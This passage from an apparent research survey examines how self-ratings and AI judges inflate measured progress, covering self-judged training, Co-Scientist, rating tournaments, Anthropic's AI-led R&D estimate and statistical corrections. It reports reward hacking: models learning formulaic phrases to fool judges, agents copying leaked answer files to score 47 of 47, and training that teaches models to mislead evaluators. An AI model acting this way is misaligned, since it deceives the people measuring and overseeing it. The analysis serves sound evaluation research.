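The ordinary judge's prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried a stronger version, with instructions to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when unsure. With this prompt, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers.

The next version made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, and passed the shown answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the shown answer throughout. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the rate was 3.5%.

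This works because a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the one it is shown can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem rarely agree. The earlier prompt's false-positive rate of 71.9% was about ten times this limit, so that judge was either copying from the answer it saw or not following its instructions.

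The sample for this comparison included only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single mistake. Zhou's stronger evidence comes from all 1,319 test questions, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. After training, it passed 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. The comparison also makes two changes at once. The judge answers first, and a fixed matching rule replaces its verdict, so it is unclear how much each change contributes.

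Zhou then used this blind check as the training reward, and it passed none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflation, but accuracy again stayed flat.

It also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming problems, when the judges chose among 16 programs, writing their own solution first had these effects:

| Judge | Gap when scoring the program directly | Gap when solving the problem first |
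|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 38 points | 23 points |
| Qwen3 14B | not reported | 23 points |

The smallest judge did worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. This seriously limits self-judged training, in which the judge and the model it judges are equally able. The maths experiment avoided the problem because the judge could solve 93% of the questions, while the same model answering in the compact format got about 20% right. When a model can't solve a question even with full reasoning, its own answer provides little protection, and the gap can be largest on those questions. The procedure also requires answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice.

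### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also used a 4B Qwen3 model on GSM8K and at first got a much better result. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the current version of the same model then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a model rewarded using the answer key.

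When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic, repeating the final answer and adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A panel of the model and three frozen models from other developers gave a smoother reward but didn't prevent the collapse.

Stopping early avoids the problem, but knowing when to stop requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the judge. Rentschler and Roberts instead showed the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

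Known answers to one question in a hundred are enough, and Rentschler and Roberts think this is because they keep the judge's idea of correctness from drifting. The form of the reward may also help. Once the judge accepts almost everything, raising its confidence from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1 to the reward. But on a question with a known answer, a wrong reply that the judge rates 1% likely to be right scores 4.6 below one it is sure is right. The training method preserves the size of these differences, so one question with a known answer could outweigh dozens without one.

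The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to other methods. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, preventing collapse required a trustworthy check on every second training step.

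Rewarding a model for giving its own majority answer isn't quite the same as having it judge its answers, but it shows why a model can't keep learning from its own opinion. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, an answer the model gives 40% of the time rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer.

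On a set of about 17,000 maths problems, this kind of training improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried many settings, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable ones. Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. They think a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much.

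### When self-judged training helped

Self-judged training has worked better on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take a long search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They showed the judge only the final answer, so the model couldn't add persuasive commentary. With three of the four judging prompts, the model still learned to get wrong answers accepted. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as a model rewarded by an exact checker.

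However, the exact checker contributed to that success. Simonds and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false positives, which they could count only because the checker identified wrong answers. Without it, a developer would not have known which of the four prompts to trust.

He and colleagues also tried self-judging on Countdown. The judge became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit it, but then recovered while the model's true score kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B went from just above 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, but the base version improved with only one.

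The evidence is thinner for harder tasks. In another experiment, Simonds and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write its own practice problems in integration, solve them and judge the results. It reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which they describe as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They say it surpassed GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds that when a model writes its own problems, the amount of bad data that gets through filtering determines whether training collapses.

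Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect of a judge's errors on training depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. The error rate also matters. They cite a study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But in one experiment they describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions at random lowered final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

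A stronger judge can delay this kind of exploitation or make it harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained against judges that didn't reason earned rising rewards in training but falling scores from a stronger reference judge. Models trained against reasoning judges scored very highly with the reference judge, but Gupta and Joshi report that these models had learned to fool it too.

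Many of the successes also involve Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward is meaningless. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The cause is disputed, and one possibility is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included the benchmark's problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. A gain from self-judged training is therefore hard to attribute to the verdicts unless the study also includes random rewards or a model from another family.

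The strongest positive result comes from a system that used human labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to score them. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier was trained to match their scores. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaws, so mathematicians also graded its critiques. The team used those grades to train a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

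The proof writer also had to assess its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked an earlier version to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the quality of the self-assessment, so a flawed proof earned more reward if the self-assessment acknowledged the errors. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

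Human experts, as well as the verifier, graded the model's best proofs. The experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These attempts used a great deal of computing power, with up to 64 checks per proof.

Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems when each model wrote its proofs in a single attempt. DeepSeek's own verifier scored these proofs, and it had also supplied the reward for training DeepSeek's model, but not the other two. The lead may be real, but the experts' grades are much better evidence of the model's ability.

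## Research rated by the system that produced it: Co-Scientist and Anthropic's estimate of AI-led work

Google's Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them before they are tested, because testing a hypothesis about cancer, for example, may take months of laboratory work. A scientist describes a research goal, and a team of agents built on Google's Gemini models suggests hypotheses, criticises them, compares them in pairs and rewrites them. Google first described the system in a 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and later in a fuller version by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

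One agent decides which hypothesis wins each comparison, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, which rises with each win and falls with each loss. Other agents look for patterns in these results and use them to improve later hypotheses, so the ratings influence the work they measure.

Gottweis and colleagues tracked these ratings over 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups according to when the system produced them, and recorded the highest rating and the average of the top ten ratings in each group. Averaged over all the goals, both figures rose from the first group to the last, with no sign of levelling off. They interpret the rise as an improvement in quality, but caution that the rating isn't based on ground truth.

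The curve avoids the worst fault of Leela Zero's chart, which adds up results from a long chain of promotion matches, because early and late hypotheses for the same goal compete in one tournament. Picking the highest rating in each group rewards luck, but if the groups are the same size, this should raise the whole curve without making it steeper.

A 200-point rise means the judge would choose the later hypothesis about 76% of the time, but it doesn't measure how much better that hypothesis is. Suppose two proposals are identical except that one includes a sentence about safety, and the judge picks that one 91% of the time. Their ratings would differ by 400 points, although a scientist might consider the added sentence trivial. So even a judge with good taste would produce ratings that aren't proportional to quality.

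The judge may also give higher ratings for features that scientists don't value, and later hypotheses have had more time to acquire those features. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system doesn't directly optimise the rating, which they say rises because of feedback between the agents. That is a weaker pressure than training on a judge's verdicts. But repeated selection and rewriting can exploit a judge's mistakes without any training, so the fact that ratings didn't level off isn't evidence that quality was still rising.

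In a second experiment, seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult goals and their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's answers eventually received higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the answers of five other models, but these ratings also came from its own tournament. The judge does not seem to have ranked the models simply by family, since OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive. Still, the experiment can't show whether the experts would have agreed that Co-Scientist's answers were better than their own.

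### What the outside checks support

The 2025 preprint checked the ratings against an answer key, using Co-Scientist's answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions.

This is good evidence that the tournament can rank answers sensibly when the questions have known answers, but weaker evidence that it can do so for new hypotheses. A model that can solve a GPQA question can compare each answer with its own solution, the kind of check that worked in Zhou's maths experiments. It has no solution to compare with an untested idea about liver disease. The result also doesn't show how much improvement an extra 100 points represents, since accuracy stops at 100% while ratings can keep rising.

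Blind ratings by human experts are a more direct measure of how well the system serves its purpose. On 11 research goals, experts gave Co-Scientist's hypotheses the highest average scores for novelty and impact, and preferred them overall to those of the other AI systems. The sample is small, and the error bars make the results look more precise than they are. The bars show "probable errors", ranges that should contain the true value only half the time. A conventional 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide.

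These experts compared finished hypotheses from different systems, which supports the claim that Co-Scientist beat ordinary models at the time. To test the rising curve, they would have needed to compare early and late hypotheses from Co-Scientist itself, without knowing which was which. Eleven such comparisons would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on how often experts preferred the later hypothesis. One comparison for each of the 203 goals would reduce that to about 7 points.

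The laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs to try against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to the preprint, three of five such drugs reduced the survival of cancer cells in the laboratory. Of three further candidates with less earlier evidence behind them, one, KIRA6, had the same effect.

These results show that some of the system's suggestions work in cell cultures. They provide little evidence about the rating's accuracy, because experts helped choose the drugs and the tests didn't include low-rated drugs for comparison. If half of the low-rated drugs had also worked, the rating would have been almost useless for choosing among the drugs.

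Two other projects have the same limit. Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis that showed promising effects in small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Its suggestion for how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published, which is impressive but only a single case.

### Tournaments settled by facts

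A tournament doesn't need a judge if a program can check who won. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models write short programs and predict what one another's programs will print. Running a program gives the right answer.

A game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, every model sets one multiple-choice question and answers all the questions, including its own. The prompt encourages models to write questions that they can answer and their rivals can't, and the system rejects any question too similar to the same model's earlier ones. It repeats each question with the options shuffled until it has a stable estimate of a model's chance of answering correctly. The model with the higher chance wins, but a difference of less than five percentage points is a draw. TrueSkill turns these results into ratings.

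In games between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Sonnet always ranked first and Haiku last, regardless of how much the models could see of earlier questions and results. In a larger experiment with six models, weaker models could write questions that reliably separated stronger ones. This is useful because a judge may be unreliable when rating an essay by a more capable writer, while a program's output doesn't depend on who wrote it.

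Gould and colleagues also found that models can write questions that favour themselves. If each model does this equally, the advantages partly cancel out, but a family with several models in the pool could still benefit. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and six models set the questions. A scores 60% against B on questions from itself and from a sibling, 40% on B's questions, and 50% on the other three models' questions. A then averages 51.7%, so the selection of questions alone gives it a lead of about 12 Elo points, even though every answer is marked correctly.

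*DataTrace*, a 2027 conference paper by Kwok, Lin and Luo, separates the two more clearly because it rates models both on fixed tasks and on tasks that adapt to them. The researchers planted faults in databases and asked AI agents to find the cause. An agent wins if it names the faulty object and has inspected at least half of a recorded path of evidence leading to it. Otherwise, the task generator wins. Every rating starts at 1,500.

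For the fixed test, each model made two attempts at the same 64 tasks. The table shows five of the 17 models with ratings.

| Model | Found the cause | Found it with enough evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 1,588 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 1,524 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.6% | 26.0% | 1,255 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1,229 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 1,157 |

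The ratings put all 17 models in the same order as the third column, but this isn't independent confirmation, because a model wins by finding the cause with enough evidence. The published ratings are within about a point of 989 plus 10.23 times the percentage in that column, so they add almost no information to it.

The fixed tasks do provide an anchor, because the researchers planted the faults and know the causes. The tasks' evidence rule is less certain because it accepts only one path for each task. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that follows a single shortest route to the fault could fail to meet it.

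In self-play, the generator looks for tasks that its solver handles badly. The solver's and generator's ratings add up to 3,000, so a solver rated 1,530 has only a slight lead over its own generator. GPT-5 was rated 1,530 and Qwen 3.6 27B was rated 1,519, but Qwen found the cause with enough evidence in 56% of its tasks, compared with 38% for GPT-5. Each rating measures how a solver did on tasks chosen for it, so the ratings can't be used to tell which solver is better.

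Qwen3 30B provides a rough test of whether a self-play gain carries over to fixed tasks. Its average rating rose from 1,438 to 1,666 over six rounds in which the tasks adapted to the model and the model trained on them. On the fixed tasks, the trained model still found the cause in only 3.9% of attempts, and its diagnoses with enough evidence rose from two to four out of 128. The rating gain could be inflation, but the fixed tasks were almost too hard for this model to show any progress, and the final self-play rating had an error of 161 points. A stronger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, also improved only slightly on the fixed tasks, from 50.8% to 52.8%.

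Kwok and colleagues present the self-play results as observations about these particular runs, which they warn were too short to establish convergence. Scoring against a known answer instead of using a judge removes one source of error, but comparing results over time still requires some tasks that don't change.

### Anthropic's 26%

A company's research offers few tasks of that kind. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks, and the estimate depends heavily on what that word means.

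The estimate is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the estimate distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work in which AI makes the more consequential decisions, such as where to take the research next.

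Anthropic's scale reportedly builds on a list of research tasks by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The list divides an AI company's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and says it may misdescribe or omit some tasks. The list provides common terms for describing automation, but its scores are the researchers' judgments and can't be used to verify other ratings.

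Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so they can monitor measures such as this one. These evaluators could rate a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. If a person came up with the idea for a project and Claude chose all the experiments, a human rater and a model might reasonably disagree about whether the person or Claude led it.

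### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

The formula for a judge's pass rate also applies here, with the true share of AI-led work replacing the model's accuracy. T is now the share of AI-led work that the rater labels correctly, and F is the share of other work that it wrongly labels as AI-led.

If T is 80% and F is zero, a reported share of 26% means the true share is 32.5%. The rater's mistakes could therefore make the estimate too low as well as too high.

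Less than 1% of the work counted as AI-led in February, so F can't have been much above 1% that month. If F was the same in August, it added at most about one percentage point to the 26%. A rater that gives AI too much credit at a constant rate therefore can't explain the rise.

But F can change even if the rater's standards don't. In February, people may have clearly led most of the work. By August, much more of it may have been close to the line between collaborating and leading. Suppose AI truly led 15% of the work in August and nearly led another 44%. A rater that wrongly counts a quarter of the close cases as AI-led will report 26%. If only 2% of the work was close to the line in February, the same error rate would have added just half a point then. The rater would have exaggerated both the August level and the increase since February.

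Changing the rating model or its instructions between the two months could also affect the trend. Having one fixed model rate both months would avoid this, but August's work came from newer versions of Claude, and a judge that favours its own family might give the versions closest to it more credit for taking the initiative. There is no evidence that this happened. Blind human ratings from both months would show whether it did, while ratings from August alone could correct the level of that month's estimate but not the trend.

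Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude's share of the work can rise without people leading less work. If people led 100 pieces of work in each month and Claude led 1 in February and 35 in August, its share would rise from 1% to 26%. Whether this example fits Anthropic's estimate depends on how Anthropic weights large and small pieces of work. A count of tasks would also rise if Claude split the same work into smaller tasks.

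### The pace of research as an outside check

Anthropic did allow METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine a related question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's AI was improving. The work took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with employees (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

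The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can check only part of the argument.

A doubling of pace doesn't confirm the 26% estimate, because it would also be compatible with a share of 10% or 40%. If the work that Claude led took people no time and everything else took as long as before, people would get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as much work. The rest of a twofold acceleration would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from Claude's help with the 74% of work it didn't lead. METR's findings do support the broader claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably.

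*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts are very sensitive to rating errors. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. If the true figure for August was 15%, as in the example above, the line reaches 50% nine months later, in November 2027.

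## Which outside references corrected the ratings, and what a pipeline needs

The table compares the internal score in each of the seven cases with the best outside reference available.

| Case | Internal score | Outside reference | Size of the gap | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, summer 2018 | Sum of promotion matches | ELF v0, frozen | Gains overstated three to five times | Lucky promotions, probably also shared weaknesses |
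| Stockfish 16 to 18 | Matches against its own earlier releases | Independent rating lists | Up to 92 points officially, 20 to 44 on the lists | Unclear: openings, test conditions, perhaps self-play |
| KataGo | Ratings among its own networks | An adversary trained to beat it | One loss predicted in about 5 million games; it lost 97% | A weakness its networks share |
| Judges and their families | Support from a judge of the same family | Judges from other families | 6.7 percentage points | Familiar wording or shared standards |
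| Model-graded code | Verdicts of a Qwen judge | Test runs | A 16-point fall on the tests, 0.7 points with the judge | Broken programs accepted, with 128 attempts per problem |
| Self-judged training | Pass rate under the model's own verdicts | Hidden answer key | Pass rate up 22 points, accuracy unchanged | Training against the judge |
| Self-rated research | Co-Scientist's ratings, Anthropic's 26% | Partial checks only | Not measured | Unknown |

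The gaps are in different units, so the table can't rank the cases. The references also differ in quality. An answer key shows that a verdict was wrong, while judges from other families show only that a related judge disagrees with them.

### Which anchor corrects which cause

An overall rating level with no outside reference is the easiest fault to correct. One outside opponent of roughly the right strength, with a known rating on another list, is enough to align the lineage's overall level with that list, but it doesn't correct rating gaps that are too wide.

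Correcting the inflation caused by lucky results requires new games. These can be played within the lineage, as long as they aren't used to choose the winner. Vargo's match between Leela Zero networks eleven promotions apart showed only about half of the charted gain. Stockfish's regression tests serve the same purpose, though the *Fishtest faq* warns that the difference between two such results has a larger error than either result alone.

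More games or verdicts from the same lineage can't reveal a weakness or preference that all its members share. A single opponent from outside the lineage may share it too, as ELF shared Leela Zero's trouble with ladders. A varied set of opponents is safer, especially if one was trained to find weaknesses. Where ratings depend on preference, they have to be checked against human judgments. Rewriting the judge's instructions can't replace that check. When Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria from their medical test, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

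Optimisation against the scorer is the hardest of the four causes to correct, because it can make a reference unreliable even if it worked well at the start. The remedy is a reference kept out of training and selection, preferably one whose result doesn't depend on how convincing an answer looks. A hidden answer key deals with all four causes, but only for questions with known answers.

### Frozen opponents and the need for a ladder

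A frozen opponent from outside the lineage takes little computing to use. Matches against ELF v0 took Leela Zero's volunteers about as much computing as promotion matches, and Facebook had already trained it. But such an opponent loses value as a reference if the lineage trains on its games, and it becomes less informative as the lineage pulls ahead of it.

If a program scores p over n games without draws, its measured lead has a standard error of about

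174/√(n × p(1 − p)) Elo points

where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

| Score against the anchor | Lead | Standard error over 400 games | Games needed for an error of 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 17 | 400 |
| 76% | 200 | 20 | 550 |
| 91% | 402 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 99% | 798 | 87 | 10,100 |

At 99%, the program loses about four games in 400. Its measured lead is 849 points if it happens to lose three and 759 if it loses five.

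Using an intermediate opponent reduces the error in measuring a large rating gap. If the gap is 800 points and 400 games are available, having each system play 200 games against an opponent rated halfway between them reduces the error from about 88 points to 60. A direct match is impractical for a gap of 1,600 points, since the weaker system would win once in 10,000 games. Four steps of 400 points, with 100 games each, measure the same gap with an error of about 120 points. Steps of roughly 400 points use a fixed number of games most efficiently, because with smaller steps, the error added by the extra matches outweighs the reduction in error per match.

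This calculation assumes that rating differences add up, which they may not, so some matches should skip a rung to test this. It also assumes that the programs used as rungs remain in the pool. On the Go server CGOS, Crazy Stone's rating fell by 447 points after three years, during which many of the mid-strength programs had probably left.

The ladder's reference opponents must also come from outside the lineage, or its ratings can be inflated as Leela Zero's were. Facebook AI released 1,500 intermediate models from ELF OpenGo's training along with the finished one, enough for a ladder with very small steps. These models would have been better reference opponents for Leela Zero than its own old networks, though they come from one training run and probably share many blind spots. A mixture of programs from several developers would be safer.

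### Perfect play

In a few games, developers can rate their systems against an opponent that plays perfectly. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by self-play on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so each network's rating measures how far it is from perfect play.

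To get the ratings, Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played about 700 million games among them, 1,024 for each pair. This took about 100 hours on graphics cards, compared with 500 for the training. The best networks then played 128 games against MoHex and roughly broke even. (Hex has no draws, but each side played first in half of the games.)

No network can become too strong for this anchor to measure, so a rating well above zero means something is wrong with the measurement. But MoHex beats a weak network every time, and those games give little information about how weak it is. Jones's ratings for weaker snapshots therefore still depend on games among networks trained in the same way.

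If a network breaks even with MoHex over 128 games, its measured rating still has a standard error of about 31 points. The result also doesn't prove that the network plays perfectly, since MoHex may never lead it into the positions it misjudges, just as ordinary opponents never led KataGo into the ring-shaped positions where it fails. The main limit is that no opponent like MoHex exists for full-size Go, chess or essay writing.

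### Answer keys and program runs

Most of the work in using an answer key comes at the start, when people write the questions and check the answers. Scoring then takes almost no effort. The key stops being useful if the answers leak or once most models get nearly everything right.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a leak in a commercial system that reviews contracts. AI agents found files left over from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. Without the files or any tools, the same system scored 68.1%.

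A mistake in the answer key exposed the cheating. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent reading the contract honestly would do that, yet the agents had "passed" the case. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method takes little effort, but it detects only copying from the key and not, for example, exposure to similar questions in training.

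Errors in an answer key can also do harm. In another of Wahi's systems, a data-processing error had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent lost credit for correctly reporting that one of them lacked required tax clauses. An automatic optimiser then raised the agent's score by deleting the tax rules from its instructions, which made it worse at the job.

Program runs need the same care, and so does the code that reads their results. Wahi had an optimiser rewrite a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to experts' scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, the software silently recorded a 3 for each, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken version. An evaluation should count unreadable output as a failed run instead of filling in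 a default score.

### How exam boards replace their questions

Exam boards have long had to replace old questions while keeping scores comparable from year to year. If this year's students score higher than last year's, either the students are better or the paper is easier. To separate the two, a board repeats some questions, called anchor items, in both papers. Linking papers this way is called test equating.

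The Rasch model, a standard tool for comparing scores on different tests, has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question as the opponent and its difficulty as the opponent's rating. Suppose a model scored 60% on last year's benchmark and its successor scores 72% on this year's, a difference of 94 Elo points. On the questions that appear in both, the score rose only from 60% to 65%, or 37 points. If the repeated questions were typical of last year's, the other 57 points come from the new questions being easier.

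Equating develops the ladder further by adding rules for replacing the rungs. Each exam reuses some questions from the previous one, so no question has to stay secret forever. By a common rule of thumb, the repeated questions should make up at least a fifth of the exam and cover the same topics in the same proportions. Exam boards also check each repeated question. If most show a gain of about 5 points and one shows a gain of 30, that question has probably leaked, and the board can drop it from the link.

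Exam boards have thousands of test-takers for each question, but a developer comparing two models has only two. With 200 repeated questions, the 37-point gain above could have a standard error of about 36 points. The developer would need many more repeated questions, or results from many other models to establish how hard each question is.

### Blind human labels

When no program can check the work, the reference is a person who doesn't know which system produced each output. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three labellers under quality rules set in advance, and the other two still agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.48.

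At that rate, 400 agreed labels take about 600 pairs and 1,200 readings. The agreed pairs also tend to be the easier ones, so a judge's error rate on them is probably lower than its error rate on the full set.

Human labels go out of date because they describe answers by a particular version of a system. They can also fail in the same way as a judge's verdicts if the system trains on them. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. The people who label for the evaluation should therefore not also supply the training reward.

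### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Since people are expensive, developers would like to label a few answers and use them to correct a judge that scores the rest. Rearranging the earlier equation for the pass rate, with T and F again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge passes, gives

accuracy = (pass rate − F)/(T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and derives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in T and F.

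Zhou's maths experiment shows both how well it can work and how badly it can fail. Before training, the judge passed 71.6% of answers, with T at 0.964 and F at 0.651:

(0.716 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651) = 21%

The true figure was 20.9%. After training, the pass rate was 93.8%. With the same T and F, the formula gives

(0.938 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651) = 92%

The true figure was 20.2%. The correction had removed only about two points of a 74-point error.

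Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as T and F stay the same. Training against the judge violates that condition. F rose to 0.906 in the run that Zhou reports in detail.

A developer therefore needs to measure the judge again after any optimisation against it. Even then, the formula may be inaccurate. With the new values of T and F, it gives 54%, still far from the truth. Those values come from one run, whose figures imply a pass rate of about 91.8%, while the 93.8% is an average of three runs. This two-point mismatch matters so much because T − F has shrunk to 0.059, and dividing by it turns each point of error in the pass rate into 17 points of error in the result.

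T and F can also differ between two models that have never trained against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with a shared T and F widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (T − F was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

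Family preference doesn't explain this error. A judge from Gemma's own family, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after. Using separate values of T and F for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for the Mistral judge then ran from −64 to +53 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2023, which they called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the answers, the judge scores all of them, and the average difference between judge and people in the sample serves as an estimate of the judge's bias:

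estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − average of (judge − human) in the sample

There is no division by T − F, so a poor judge doesn't make the estimate explode. But it can still add noise. A later version, PPI++, therefore adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

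Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The labelled sample shows which value gives the smallest error.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derived formulas for each method's error. For 200 human labels and a judge that has scored a very large number of other answers, the formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points.

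| Judge | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen formula | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's, before training | 2.9 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Zhou's, after training | 2.8 | 33 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| One that is right 95% of the time, on a task with 50% accuracy | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

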